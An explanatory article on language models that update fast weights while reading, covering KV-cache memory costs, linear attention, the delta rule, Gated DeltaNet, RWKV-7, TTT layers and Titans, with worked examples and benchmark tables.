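# Language models that change their own weights to remember, and what they could mean for AI progress

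## How language models remember, and what changing the weights would add

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most language models stop changing when training ends. They hold information from a later conversation in a separate working store, which the software running the model can delete when the conversation ends. Since 2024, several research groups have built models that keep taking small training steps while they run, which records what they have read in some of their own weights. The main designs are TTT (test-time training) layers, Titans, TTT-E2E and Hope. What they would add depends on how an ordinary model remembers and on the resources this takes.

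### Prediction and training

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The model calculates these probabilities using its weights, the network's adjustable numbers. Even a fairly small modern model has billions of them.

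Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Researchers average this over a long text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 17 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had been picking among 17 equally likely tokens. Small differences in loss can matter. A loss lower by 0.02 means a perplexity about 2% lower, and *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced TTT-E2E, treats a difference in loss as negligible only when it is as small as 0.001.

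Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The training program works out, for every weight at once, how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight (the list of these slopes is the gradient), and then moves each weight a little way downhill:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, \nabla L(W)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats the step over a vast body of text, and then it stops.

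As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting a model doesn't change its weights, only the context and the activations, which are temporary values inside the network. Models can still learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. So a network must have some way of using what it has just read without changing its weights.

### The two memories of a transformer

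A transformer, the most widely used type of network for language, uses attention to carry information between tokens. It is a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Hope, describes the MLPs as holding what the network learned in pretraining and attention as holding the current context. It compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new lasting ones. The division between MLPs and attention is slightly oversimplified, because attention blocks also have trained weights, but the paper is right that nothing moves from the context into the trained weights.

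Attention works like a search. Three matrices of trained weights turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the output. For the token at position *i*:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{i} \exp\left(q_i^\top k_\ell / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

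Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. Suppose the context has three tokens whose scores, after division by √*d*, are 2, 1 and 0. The formula turns these into shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the three values mixed in those proportions. The division is meant to help training. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, suggests that without it, long vectors produce large scores, which make the gradients too small to learn from.

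A token's key and value stay the same once the model has computed them, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. This store, called the key-value (KV) cache, is all that the network itself carries forward from the conversation. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes it as a memory that grows by appending and compresses nothing. That is why a transformer with full attention, meaning attention over every earlier token, is so good at retrieving an exact name or number from far back in a text, and why the cache gets so large.

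### What the growing store costs

Attention runs several searches side by side in each layer, and each set of keys and values belongs to a key-value head. The size of the cache is then a plain multiplication: two (one key and one value), times the number of layers, times the key-value heads per layer, times the length of each vector, times the bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). With vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, one token needs

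$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}.$$

The record of a text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore takes up 16 GiB of memory, about as much as the model's weights at two bytes each. Each additional user with a text of that length needs another 16 GiB.

Llama 3 already uses less memory by having its 32 query heads per layer share 8 key-value heads in groups. With a separate key and value for each query head, the same text would need 64 GiB. Such savings shrink the amount per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the text. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) makes this point and calculates that the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 needs 42 GB at 128,000 tokens and 328 GB at a million, more than four of Nvidia's H100 processors can hold together. Longer texts also take more time per token, because the model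 goes through all the stored keys for each new token. The work per token therefore rises with the length of the text, and the work of reading the whole text rises with the square of its length.

Remembering a person over months by keeping the cache would take a lot of storage. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes keeping the cache of every session between a personal assistant and its user. At 30,000 tokens a day, it estimates that this would take between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes per user per year for most of the models it considers. A year of the text itself would fit in 49 megabytes.

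### A state of fixed size

A model's state is everything it carries forward from earlier tokens. The KV cache is a state that grows with each token. A recurrent network instead keeps an array of fixed size and rewrites it as each token comes in, so the state takes the same amount of memory however long the text is. *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) compares the two. At 131,072 tokens, the cache of a 1-billion-weight Llama model takes 4 GB, nearly 22,000 times as much as the paper's recurrent state, which takes 192 KB at any length.

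That ratio compares only storage. A 192 KB state is unlikely to reproduce a novel word for word, because a state of fixed size has to compress, and when it runs short of room, new associations interfere with old ones.

Many designers therefore mix full-attention and recurrent layers in a hybrid model. Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers, of which 16 use full attention and 48 use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state. *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that the model's cache takes 8 GiB for 128K tokens, plus the state of the recurrent layers. If all 64 layers used the same full attention, the cache would take 32 GiB.

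A fixed state can also be large. In the 760-million-weight version of TTT-E2E, Tandon and colleagues let 88 million weights change as the model reads. At two bytes each, those weights take up 176 MB for every text in progress, about as much as the 8-billion-weight Llama's cache uses for the first 1,300 tokens. The fixed state uses less memory than a cache once the text passes some length, but it may well use more for a short exchange.

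### Fast weights, slow weights and the two loops

The 88 million numbers in that example are weights. In all the designs named at the start, the state is a network, or part of one, and the model remembers by training it. Slow weights are the parameters that ordinary training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Fast weights are parameters that the model updates from its input while it is running. Tandon and colleagues trace the idea to the 1980s.

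*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) sets out the usual form, in which every token brings a write and then a read:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; k_t, v_t), \qquad o_t = f(q_t; W_t)$$

The first equation is the gradient descent step from before, applied to the fast weights *W*. The loss ℓ is commonly the squared distance between the value vector *v* and the small network *f*'s output for the key *k*. Minimizing this loss teaches the memory to output a token's value when given its key, which is called key-value binding. In the second equation, the updated network takes the query as input and returns the layer's output.

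A memory with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 0.8. The memory returns 0 × 1 = 0, so the squared error is 0.64 and its slope is −1.6. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight moves to 0.4. A query of 1 would now return 0.4, halfway to the right answer, and a second write of the same pair would bring it to 0.6. After a write, the model can discard the key and the value. Only the change in the weight remains, and later writes will change the same weight further.

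The inner loop is the whole run of such updates over one sequence. Left to itself it would make a poor memory, because someone has to settle which keys and values are worth binding, how big the steps should be and where the fast weights should start. The outer loop settles these things. It is ordinary training, and it sets the slow weights, including the starting values of the fast weights. The training program takes a text, lets the inner loop run over it exactly as it would in use, and measures how well the model predicts each token along the way. Then it adjusts the slow weights so that the next inner loop will serve prediction better. Writing θ for all the slow weights, the outer loop looks for

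$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{X} \left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p\left(x_t \mid x_{<t};\, \theta, W_{t-1}\right) \right]$$

where *X* is a training text of *T* tokens and $W_{t-1}$ is whatever the inner loop has produced by that point. Since $W_{t-1}$ is itself the result of gradient steps, the outer loop has to take gradients of gradients, which is slow. Once the model is in use, only the inner loop runs.

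The two loops can optimize different losses. With key-value binding, the inner loss is computed only from vectors inside one layer, while the outer loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. Among the main designs, only TTT-E2E uses next-token prediction for both.

These methods differ less from what a transformer already does than the phrase "changes its own weights" suggests. If the small network is a single matrix, a gradient step on its weights can be the same arithmetic as an update to the state of a recurrent layer. Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of in-context learning because the model loses what it has learned when the context is gone.

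### Three things that "modifies its own weights" can mean

The phrase covers at least three kinds of system, and they raise very different questions.

A temporary weight change follows a rule that the outer loop has learned, and the software discards it when the sequence or session ends. TTT layers, Titans and TTT-E2E all make temporary changes, and so do Gated DeltaNet layers if their state counts as weights. *Titans* calls its module a long-term memory because it covers a longer stretch of text than attention does, but the memory doesn't last beyond the sequence or session. Most newer work also uses temporary changes. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates selective, and *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) lets several layers share one set of fast weights.

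A lasting weight change carries over to later sessions. For example, a company may retrain its chatbot on recent news, which changes the model for every user at once. Hope is designed to update more continuously, with blocks of weights that change at different speeds so that the slower ones keep what the faster ones lose. In one variant, though, the faster blocks still return to their starting values when their stretch of context ends. One could also save a TTT model's fast weights and reload them the next day, but the usual outer loop doesn't prepare the model for this, because it rewards updates that help with the rest of the same text. Any lasting change also risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on something new.

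Some models choose or write their own updates. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which the model writes its own training text and can pick settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent then updates the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) went further with a 27-billion-weight model that edited its own weights by writing and running code, without gradients. Hope fits this category only loosely, because its memory modules compute the target values for their own updates but the model doesn't reason about what to change.

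These kinds overlap, because how long a change lasts is separate from where it comes from. SEAL's updates are both self-written and meant to last, and Hope has elements of all three kinds. Most published results concern temporary changes. They measure how well a model predicts or retrieves within one long text and how fast it runs, so they are weak evidence about a model that keeps accumulating changes for months.

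## Memory as a single matrix rewritten at every token

The simplest fast-weight memory is one matrix that the model changes slightly for every token. The idea is much older than the transformer. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) described a pair of networks. The first has slow weights and learns to produce weight changes for the second, whose fast weights serve as short-term memory. Researchers call such a system a fast weight programmer. Networks with fast-changing weights existed in the 1980s, but according to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent to compute the changes quickly for itself or for another network.

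In an early experiment, *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) trained a system to remember which of three slots a driver had parked in. The system received the slot's identity for a single time step, among random distracting inputs. Whenever the input "where is my car?" came on, the second network had to output the right slot. It learned this within 6,000 time steps, using a strong temporary link between the question and the slot.

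Weights can hold a lot of such information because a network has many more weights than units. With 128 inputs and 128 outputs, the second network would have 16,384 weights. Setting each weight separately would take 16,384 outputs from the first network, so the 1991 paper also described a method that needs fewer. The first network produces one number for each input and one for each output of the second, 256 in all, and each weight changes by the product of the numbers for its input and output. Today's models do the same, and the two lists of numbers are called the key and the value.

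### Attention without the softmax

The softmax is the step of the attention formula that turns scores into shares. Without it (and without the scaling by √*d*), the output is simply each value multiplied by its key's match with the query, all added up. The terms can then be regrouped:

$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j \left(k_j^\top q_t\right) = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j k_j^\top\right) q_t$$

The sum in the last pair of brackets doesn't involve the query. The model can therefore keep it as a running total, *M*, and discard the individual keys and values:

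$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = M_t q_t$$

The first equation describes writing to the matrix, and the second describes reading from it. The entry in row *a* and column *b* of $v_t k_t^\top$ is the value's entry *a* times the key's entry *b*, as in the 1991 scheme. Attention that allows this regrouping is called linear attention, because the computation needed to read a text grows in proportion to its length. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention is equivalent to the fast weight programmers of the 1990s, apart from a division that some versions use to keep the outputs in scale.

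The softmax matters a great deal, though. Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that without it, even an endlessly growing store of keys and values can do no more than one matrix of fixed size. They also report that early linear transformers performed far worse than ordinary ones.

Part of the problem is interference. If every key has length 1, reading with an old key returns its value plus every other stored value, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the old one. The overlap is zero only if the two keys are at right angles, and a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 keys that are all at right angles to one another. Schlag and colleagues explain that storing more keys than that makes retrieval errors unavoidable.

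The additive write also cannot replace an old value with a new one. Suppose each key has two entries and each value is a single number, so that *M* is a row of two numbers, starting at (0, 0). Writing 2 under the key (1, 0) gives (2, 0). Writing 5 under the same key gives (7, 0), and a query of (1, 0) now returns 7. If a text said that a character was 2 years old and later that she was 5, the memory would return 7 as her age.

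### Correcting the old value

The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, fixes this by checking what the memory already returns. It follows from gradient descent on the squared error between the memory's answer *Mk* and the wanted value *v*:

$$\ell(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Mk - v \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla \ell(M) = (Mk - v)\,k^\top$$

One step of size β against this gradient gives

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(v_t - M_{t-1} k_t\right) k_t^\top$$

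The term in brackets is the new value minus the old answer, and only this difference goes into the matrix. For a key of length 1, the memory's answer after the write is $(1-\beta_t)$ times the old answer plus $\beta_t$ times the new value. The one-weight memory in the previous section followed this rule with $\beta_t = 0.5$, so each write moved it half of the remaining distance to the new value.

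With β = 1, the example gives the correct answer. The matrix (2, 0) returns 2 for the key (1, 0), which is 3 less than the new value of 5. The update changes the matrix to (5, 0), and the query returns 5. Schlag and colleagues built the delta rule into a linear transformer, a design now known as DeltaNet. The slow weights compute β for every token, so the outer loop can train the model to choose how much of the old value each token overwrites, from none to all of it.

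The additive write is a gradient step too, but on a different loss. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) derive it from $-\langle Mk, v\rangle$, which falls as the answer $Mk$ moves in the direction of the value $v$. This loss has no minimum, so writing the same pair again changes the matrix by as much as the first write did. The gradient of the squared error has an extra term, $M k k^\top$, which contains the current answer and so makes each write depend on the ones before it. Ouyang and colleagues leave this term out during training so that the remaining products can be summed in parallel.

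Checking the old answer protects a value only from writes under its own key. Start again from an empty memory with β = 1, and write 2 under (1, 0), which gives (2, 0). Then write −1 under (0.6, 0.8), a key that also has length 1. The memory's answer for the new key is already 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the difference is −2.2 and the matrix becomes

$$(2,\ 0) - 2.2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.68,\ -1.76).$$

The second key now returns 0.68 × 0.6 − 1.76 × 0.8 = −1, as it should. The first key returns 0.68 when it should still return 2, since nothing in the text has changed its value. The additive memory would get both wrong, returning 1.4 for the first key and 0.2 for the second.

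The delta rule makes this error even though the matrix has room for both pairs. The matrix (2, −2.75) returns both values exactly, and the rule would approach it by writing the two pairs alternately many times. But each step uses only the current pair, and a model that reads a text once gets one step per token. Storing a new value correctly therefore makes the values already stored under similar keys less accurate.

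### Forgetting on purpose

DeltaNet has the opposite problem when a text changes subject. It can replace what lies under the current key, but it has no quick way to clear out everything else. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forgetting gate α, a number between 0 and 1 that the network also computes for each token:

$$M_t = \alpha_t M_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

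Here *I* is the identity matrix. With α = 1, this is the delta rule with its terms rearranged. With a smaller α, the whole matrix shrinks first and the delta rule then corrects what remains. An α near 0 erases almost all of the memory. Suppose the memory holds 2 under (1, 0), and the model writes 5 under (0, 1) with α = 0.5 and β = 1. The new key returns 5, but the old one now returns 1, even though the keys don't overlap. Even at a steady α of 0.99, an association keeps only about 37% of its strength after 100 tokens.

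The result is Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.6-27B. To test the gate's effect, Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,000 tokens, and gave them needle tests, in which a model has to retrieve one planted detail from a long text. They included Mamba 2, a 2024 design by Dao and Gu that has the gate but writes additively. In 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet found the detail 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba 2 30.4%. The filler contained little to store, so forgetting could only hurt retrieval. In 4,000 tokens of real essays, DeltaNet fell to 18.6%, while Mamba 2 reached 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. The essays contain many details that might matter later, and without a gate these accumulate in memory.

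This is fairly good evidence that correcting and forgetting do different jobs, since the models had the same size and training data. A fixed matrix is still not as good as attention, though. In 8,000 tokens of essays, Gated DeltaNet found the number only 29.6% of the time. On retrieval tasks using real documents cut to 2,000 tokens, it averaged 30.6%, compared with 37.0% for a transformer.

### What other designs write and erase

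RWKV-7 and Dragon Hatchling, both from 2025, make further choices about what to keep. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, loosened the delta rule so that one step can treat different parts of the matrix differently. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a model from the company Pathway that takes its update from neuroscience. In one notation, the rules are:

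| Design | New memory | What it can erase |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $M + v k^\top$ | Nothing |
| DeltaNet | $M(I - \beta k k^\top) + \beta v k^\top$ | The old value under the current key |
| Mamba 2 | $\alpha M + v k^\top$ | The same fraction of everything |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha M(I - \beta k k^\top) + \beta v k^\top$ | Both of the above |
| RWKV-7 | $M\left(\mathrm{diag}(w) - \kappa (a \odot \kappa)^\top\right) + v \tilde{k}^\top$ | A chosen fraction of each column, and the value under a separate removal key |
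| Dragon Hatchling | $u_{ij} M_{ij} + g_{ij}\, y_i x_j$ for each pair of neurons | A preset fraction of each link |

Mamba 2 can't replace one value without weakening all the others. If it writes 2 and then 5 under the key (1, 0) with α = 0.5, it returns 0.5 × 2 + 5 = 6. Only α = 0 would give 5, and that would erase everything else stored in the matrix.

RWKV-7 replaces the single numbers α and β with lists, *w* and *a*, which have one entry for each column of the matrix (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). It also erases under one version of the key, the removal key κ, and writes under another, the replacement key $\tilde{k}$, so it can remove something from one place and write something else in another. Peng and colleagues limited the entries of *w* to between about 0.55 and 1, partly to keep training stable. Decay can therefore remove at most about 45% of a column in one step, whereas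 the gate in Gated DeltaNet can clear the whole matrix at once.

A recall test of RWKV-7 also suggests that the limit on right-angled keys is less strict in practice than it sounds. Peng and colleagues trained a small model with two layers, each with a 64 × 64 matrix, to recall pairs of tokens. Given 256 pairs, it recalled 73% of them, or about 187, though each matrix has room for only 64 keys at right angles. This is probably because the model doesn't need to recover the value exactly, only closely enough that the answer is nearer to the right token than to any other.

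Dragon Hatchling stores its memory as the strength of links between pairs of artificial neurons. When activity in one neuron directly precedes activity in another, the link between them grows by the product of the two activities, multiplied by a trained constant *g*. This Hebbian rule is an additive write, and because activities and links are never negative, it can't weaken a link. Links weaken only through the damping *u*, which the designers set in advance, whereas the gates in Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet depend on the text. Interference may still be limited, because few neurons are active at a time. In the version that Pathway trained, only about 5% of the entries in one of the two activity vectors were above zero, so most links receive nothing from a given token.

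The choice of what to erase also affects what a model can compute. Consider parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose the memory holds 1 under some key, and the model responds to each 1 in the string by writing the value 0 under that key with β = 2. The first write changes the stored value to 1 + 2 × (0 − 1) = −1, and the next changes it back to 1, so a negative final value means the number of 1s is odd. Decay by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a stored number but cannot flip its sign. Irie and Gershman report that models that rely on decay alone fail at parity, while DeltaNet can solve it if β can go up to 2. Peng and colleagues prove more broadly that RWKV-7 can recognize any regular language (any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check) with a constant number of layers. Their released language models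 use only part of the range of negative factors needed for these sign flips, because the full range made training unstable.

### Fast weights or an ordinary state

Researchers use different terms for the same matrix. Yang and colleagues call it a hidden state that "can be interpreted as a (fast) weight matrix". *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) calls it a fast weight matrix that serves as a memory state, and Peng and colleagues call it a "matrix-valued state of fast weights". Kosowski and colleagues use "parameters" only for the fixed connections and treat the changing ones as state.

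Some people call the matrix weights because it multiplies a vector to produce an output, as a trained layer does, and because the delta rule is a standard rule for training such a layer. Others call it a state because it normally starts at zero for each text, every text in progress has its own copy, and the trained parameters don't change. Irie and Gershman use both descriptions. They compare the fast weights to synapses that change during use, and note that the additive update is a linear recurrent network whose state could be flattened into one long vector.

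No experiment could settle whether the matrix is weights or state, because the arithmetic is identical. Thinking of it as weights has helped designers by suggesting other losses, other training rules or a deeper network in place of the matrix, although some of those deeper memories also reduce to linear attention. "State" is the less misleading word for someone who wants to know whether a model will be different tomorrow because of what it read today.

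## Memory as a small network trained while the model reads

A matrix can only store a linear relation between keys and values. If the key 1 returns 0.8 from a one-weight memory, the key 2 has to return 1.6 and the key −1 has to return −0.8, whatever the text contained. A small network with a nonlinear hidden layer does not have this restriction, and two hidden units are enough for it to return 0.8 for both 1 and −1. To write to such a memory, the model has to run gradient descent on the small network as it reads.

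### The TTT layer

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general method. Their TTT layer replaces attention in a language model, and its state is the weights *W* of a small model *f*. They reasoned that since training compresses a huge body of text into a language model's weights, it might also compress a context well. In the simplest version, *f* receives a corrupted copy of each token's vector and takes one gradient step towards reconstructing the original.

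In the full version, the outer loop sets the inner loop's task by training the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries. The inner loss is the usual one for key-value binding. The keys and values have fewer entries than the token's vector, so the memory doesn't have to store everything about the token. A trained rule also gives each token its own learning rate, which can be close to zero for tokens that aren't worth storing.

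Sun and colleagues built two versions. In TTT-Linear, *f* multiplies its input by a single square matrix. In TTT-MLP, *f* is a two-layer network whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. Both versions then normalize the result and add the input back to it, which keeps the inner training stable.

Linear attention is the special case in which *f* is a matrix that starts at zero and the model computes every token's gradient at that starting point instead of at the current weights. The memory's answer is then always zero, so the error is the whole value, and a step of size ½ adds exactly $v k^\top$. Sun and colleagues started with linear attention and made one change at a time until they reached TTT-Linear, using models with 125 million weights. Normalizing and adding back the input lowered perplexity from 15.2 to 14.1. Computing the gradients at weights refreshed every 16 tokens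 lowered it to 12.4, the largest single gain. Learned learning rates and a different surrounding architecture, with short convolutions that mix neighboring tokens, lowered it to 11.1. The large gain from refreshing the weights is consistent with the argument for the delta rule, because only a gradient at up-to-date weights takes account of what the memory already returns.

The main experiments compared both TTT versions with a transformer and with Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba 2, using models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. With the same amount of training computation, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer did about equally well on contexts of 2,000 tokens, and both TTT versions beat Mamba at 8,000. On books, the transformer and both TTT versions kept predicting better the further they read, up to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000.

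With equal computation, TTT-MLP, which has the deeper memory, did worse than TTT-Linear in short contexts and better in long ones, probably because a larger memory helps only when there is enough to store. TTT-MLP was also slow on real hardware, and Sun and colleagues left open whether its benefits would outweigh its slowness.

### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

Titans keeps the small network and the key-value loss but changes the rule for updating the weights. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of $\lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$ at the weights before the update, and $\theta_t$ for the learning rate. Each token then brings two steps:

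$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t g_t, \qquad M_t = (1 - \alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient the "surprise" of a token. For a single matrix and a key of length 1, the gradient is twice the error in the memory's answer, spread over the matrix according to the key. If the memory already returns the right value, the pair changes nothing. *Titans + MIRAS*, a Google Research blog post by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), illustrates surprise with a picture of a banana peel in a financial report. The example is a little misleading, because surprise in this sense differs from improbability. It depends on how far the memory's answer is from the right value for a word's key, so a rare word can produce a small gradient and a common word a large one.

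The blog post also describes the storage as permanent, although later tokens can overwrite it and nothing lasts beyond the session. Because nothing carries over between sessions, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "test time memorization" to "test-time training" in *ATLAS*, a follow-up to Titans.

The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ is momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent that repeats part of the previous step. The forgetting rate α sets how much the whole memory shrinks before the step is added. The network computes η, θ and α separately for each token.

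A memory with one weight shows how these interact. The key is always 1, so the gradient is 2(*M* − target). We set θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and start both *M* and *S* at zero.

| Token | Target | Gradient | *S* | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2(0 − 1) = −2 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2(0.5 − 1) = −1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 2(0.95 − 0) = 1.9 | 0.25 − 0.475 = −0.225 | 0.855 − 0.225 = 0.63 |

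At the second token the gradient has halved, but momentum keeps the step at 0.5 and the memory gets close to its target. At the third token the target is 0, and momentum slows the correction because it still pushes the memory towards 1. If the network had set η to 0 for that token, as it can when the subject changes, the memory would have dropped to 0.38. Forgetting also keeps the memory below its target in the long run. If every target were 1, the memory would overshoot to 1.13 at the third token and eventually settle at 0.91, where each new write only replaces what forgetting removes.

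Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because the tokens after a surprising one may matter even if they aren't surprising themselves. Momentum helps store those later tokens only indirectly. It carries earlier gradients forward, so it mostly writes the surprising pair again, while each later token still contributes only its own gradient.

With a single matrix and no momentum, the Titans rule is almost the same as Gated DeltaNet's, but *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the order of operations differs. Suppose the memory returns 2, the new value is 5, and the gate erases everything. Gated DeltaNet erases the 2 first, so it can then write the full 5. Titans measures the error against the old answer, so with θ = 0.5 it erases the 2 and writes only the difference, which leaves 3.

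### Three places for the memory

A memory that compresses what it reads is a poor substitute for attention over the last few sentences, so most versions of Titans have both. Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements:

- **Memory as a context (MAC).** The model splits the text into segments. For each new segment, it queries the memory and puts the answers in front of the segment, and attention reads the two together. The output of attention then trains the memory. Attention therefore filters both what the model takes from memory and what it stores there.
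- **Memory as a gate (MAG).** Sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, runs alongside the memory. Both read the same input, and a gate combines their outputs.
- **Memory as a layer (MAL).** The memory comes first and sliding-window attention reads its output, so attention sees only what the memory passes on. Most earlier hybrid models stack their layers in a similar way.

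All three also place some trained vectors, called "persistent memory", at the start of the input. These vectors never change in use. A fourth version has no attention and relies on the memory module alone.

### How much better Titans predicts

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170, 340, 400 and 760 million weights, the largest on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and the others on 15 billion. The training sequences were 4,000 tokens long. The table shows the 760-million-weight models' perplexity on WikiText (a set of Wikipedia articles) and their average accuracy on eight tests, mostly of common sense and general knowledge.

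| Model | Type | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | Full attention | 25.21 | 48.6 |
| TTT | Memory only | 24.17 | 49.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Memory only | 21.18 | 49.6 |
| Samba | Hybrid | 20.63 | 51.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet-H2 | Hybrid | 19.88 | 51.4 |
| Titans, memory alone | Memory only | 20.04 | 51.5 |
| Titans, MAC | Hybrid | 19.93 | 52.5 |
| Titans, MAG | Hybrid | 18.61 | 52.5 |
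| Titans, MAL | Hybrid | 19.07 | 50.9 |

The paper prints an average of 47.3 for TTT, but TTT's eight scores average 49.4. Titans' memory therefore outscores the TTT layer by about 2 points instead of 4.

Titans clearly beats the transformer and Gated DeltaNet here, but its lead over the transformer is surprisingly large. Sun and colleagues found that a transformer's perplexity was good, and perhaps the best, at each model size, even with contexts of 8,000 tokens. The two groups used different training data, but the transformer in the Titans comparison is so far behind most of the newer designs that it may not be a strong baseline.

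Several of the gains over the best competing hybrid, Gated DeltaNet-H2, are small. The memory alone matches it. MAC is 1.1 points more accurate but has slightly higher perplexity. MAG shows the clearest improvement, with the same gain in accuracy and about 6% lower perplexity. The paper's text says that all three hybrids beat Gated DeltaNet-H2 and Samba, but MAL's average accuracy is lower than both. This is due to one odd score, 31% on a test of social common sense where every other model scored between 38% and 42%. With a more typical 40% on that test, MAL would average about 52%.

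Average accuracy is also a weak measure of memory, since most of these tests consist of short questions. On one group of eight benchmarks in *MesaNet* (2025), a model whose attention covered only the last four tokens averaged 47.8%, compared with 49.7% for a model with a full recurrent memory. On another group of four, the same two models averaged 25.5% and 40.6%. A design can therefore gain or lose a point on tests like the first eight for reasons that have little to do with what it remembers.

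In the original abstract of the Titans paper, Behrouz and colleagues said that Titans were more effective than transformers and recent linear recurrent models. In the abstract of the conference version, they make the more modest claim that Titans are "effective compared to baselines".

The researchers also ran ablations, which help explain why the memory works. They removed one part at a time from the 400-million-weight model without attention. Perplexity is averaged over two datasets, and the last column shows results from a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long documents.

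| Version | Perplexity | Common-sense accuracy (%) | Long-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory module | 27.01 | 47.8 | 92.7 |
| One matrix instead of a deeper network | 28.49 | 47.0 | 85.3 |
| No convolutions | 28.73 | 45.8 | 90.3 |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.5 | 87.1 |
| No forgetting | 29.04 | 45.1 | 85.6 |
| No persistent vectors | 27.63 | 46.4 | 92.5 |

Removing forgetting raises perplexity the most, closely followed by removing momentum. Replacing the deep memory with a matrix lowers accuracy by less than a point on common-sense questions but by more than seven points in long contexts, which fits what Sun and colleagues found with TTT-MLP. This replacement raises perplexity less than removing the short convolutions, a common component that is not part of the memory's learning rule. Adding attention raises long-context accuracy to between 96.7% and 98.0%.

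### A reimplementation from Rome

The original paper came without code. In October 2025, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri of Sapienza University of Rome published their own version in *Titans Revisited*. They had to fill several gaps in the original description, such as whether the model's predictions come from every segment or only the last, and whether a MAC block can be stacked like an ordinary layer. They mainly tested MAC, on filling in masked words in news articles and on recommending films. They also tested the memory alone on forecasting the temperature of an electrical transformer.

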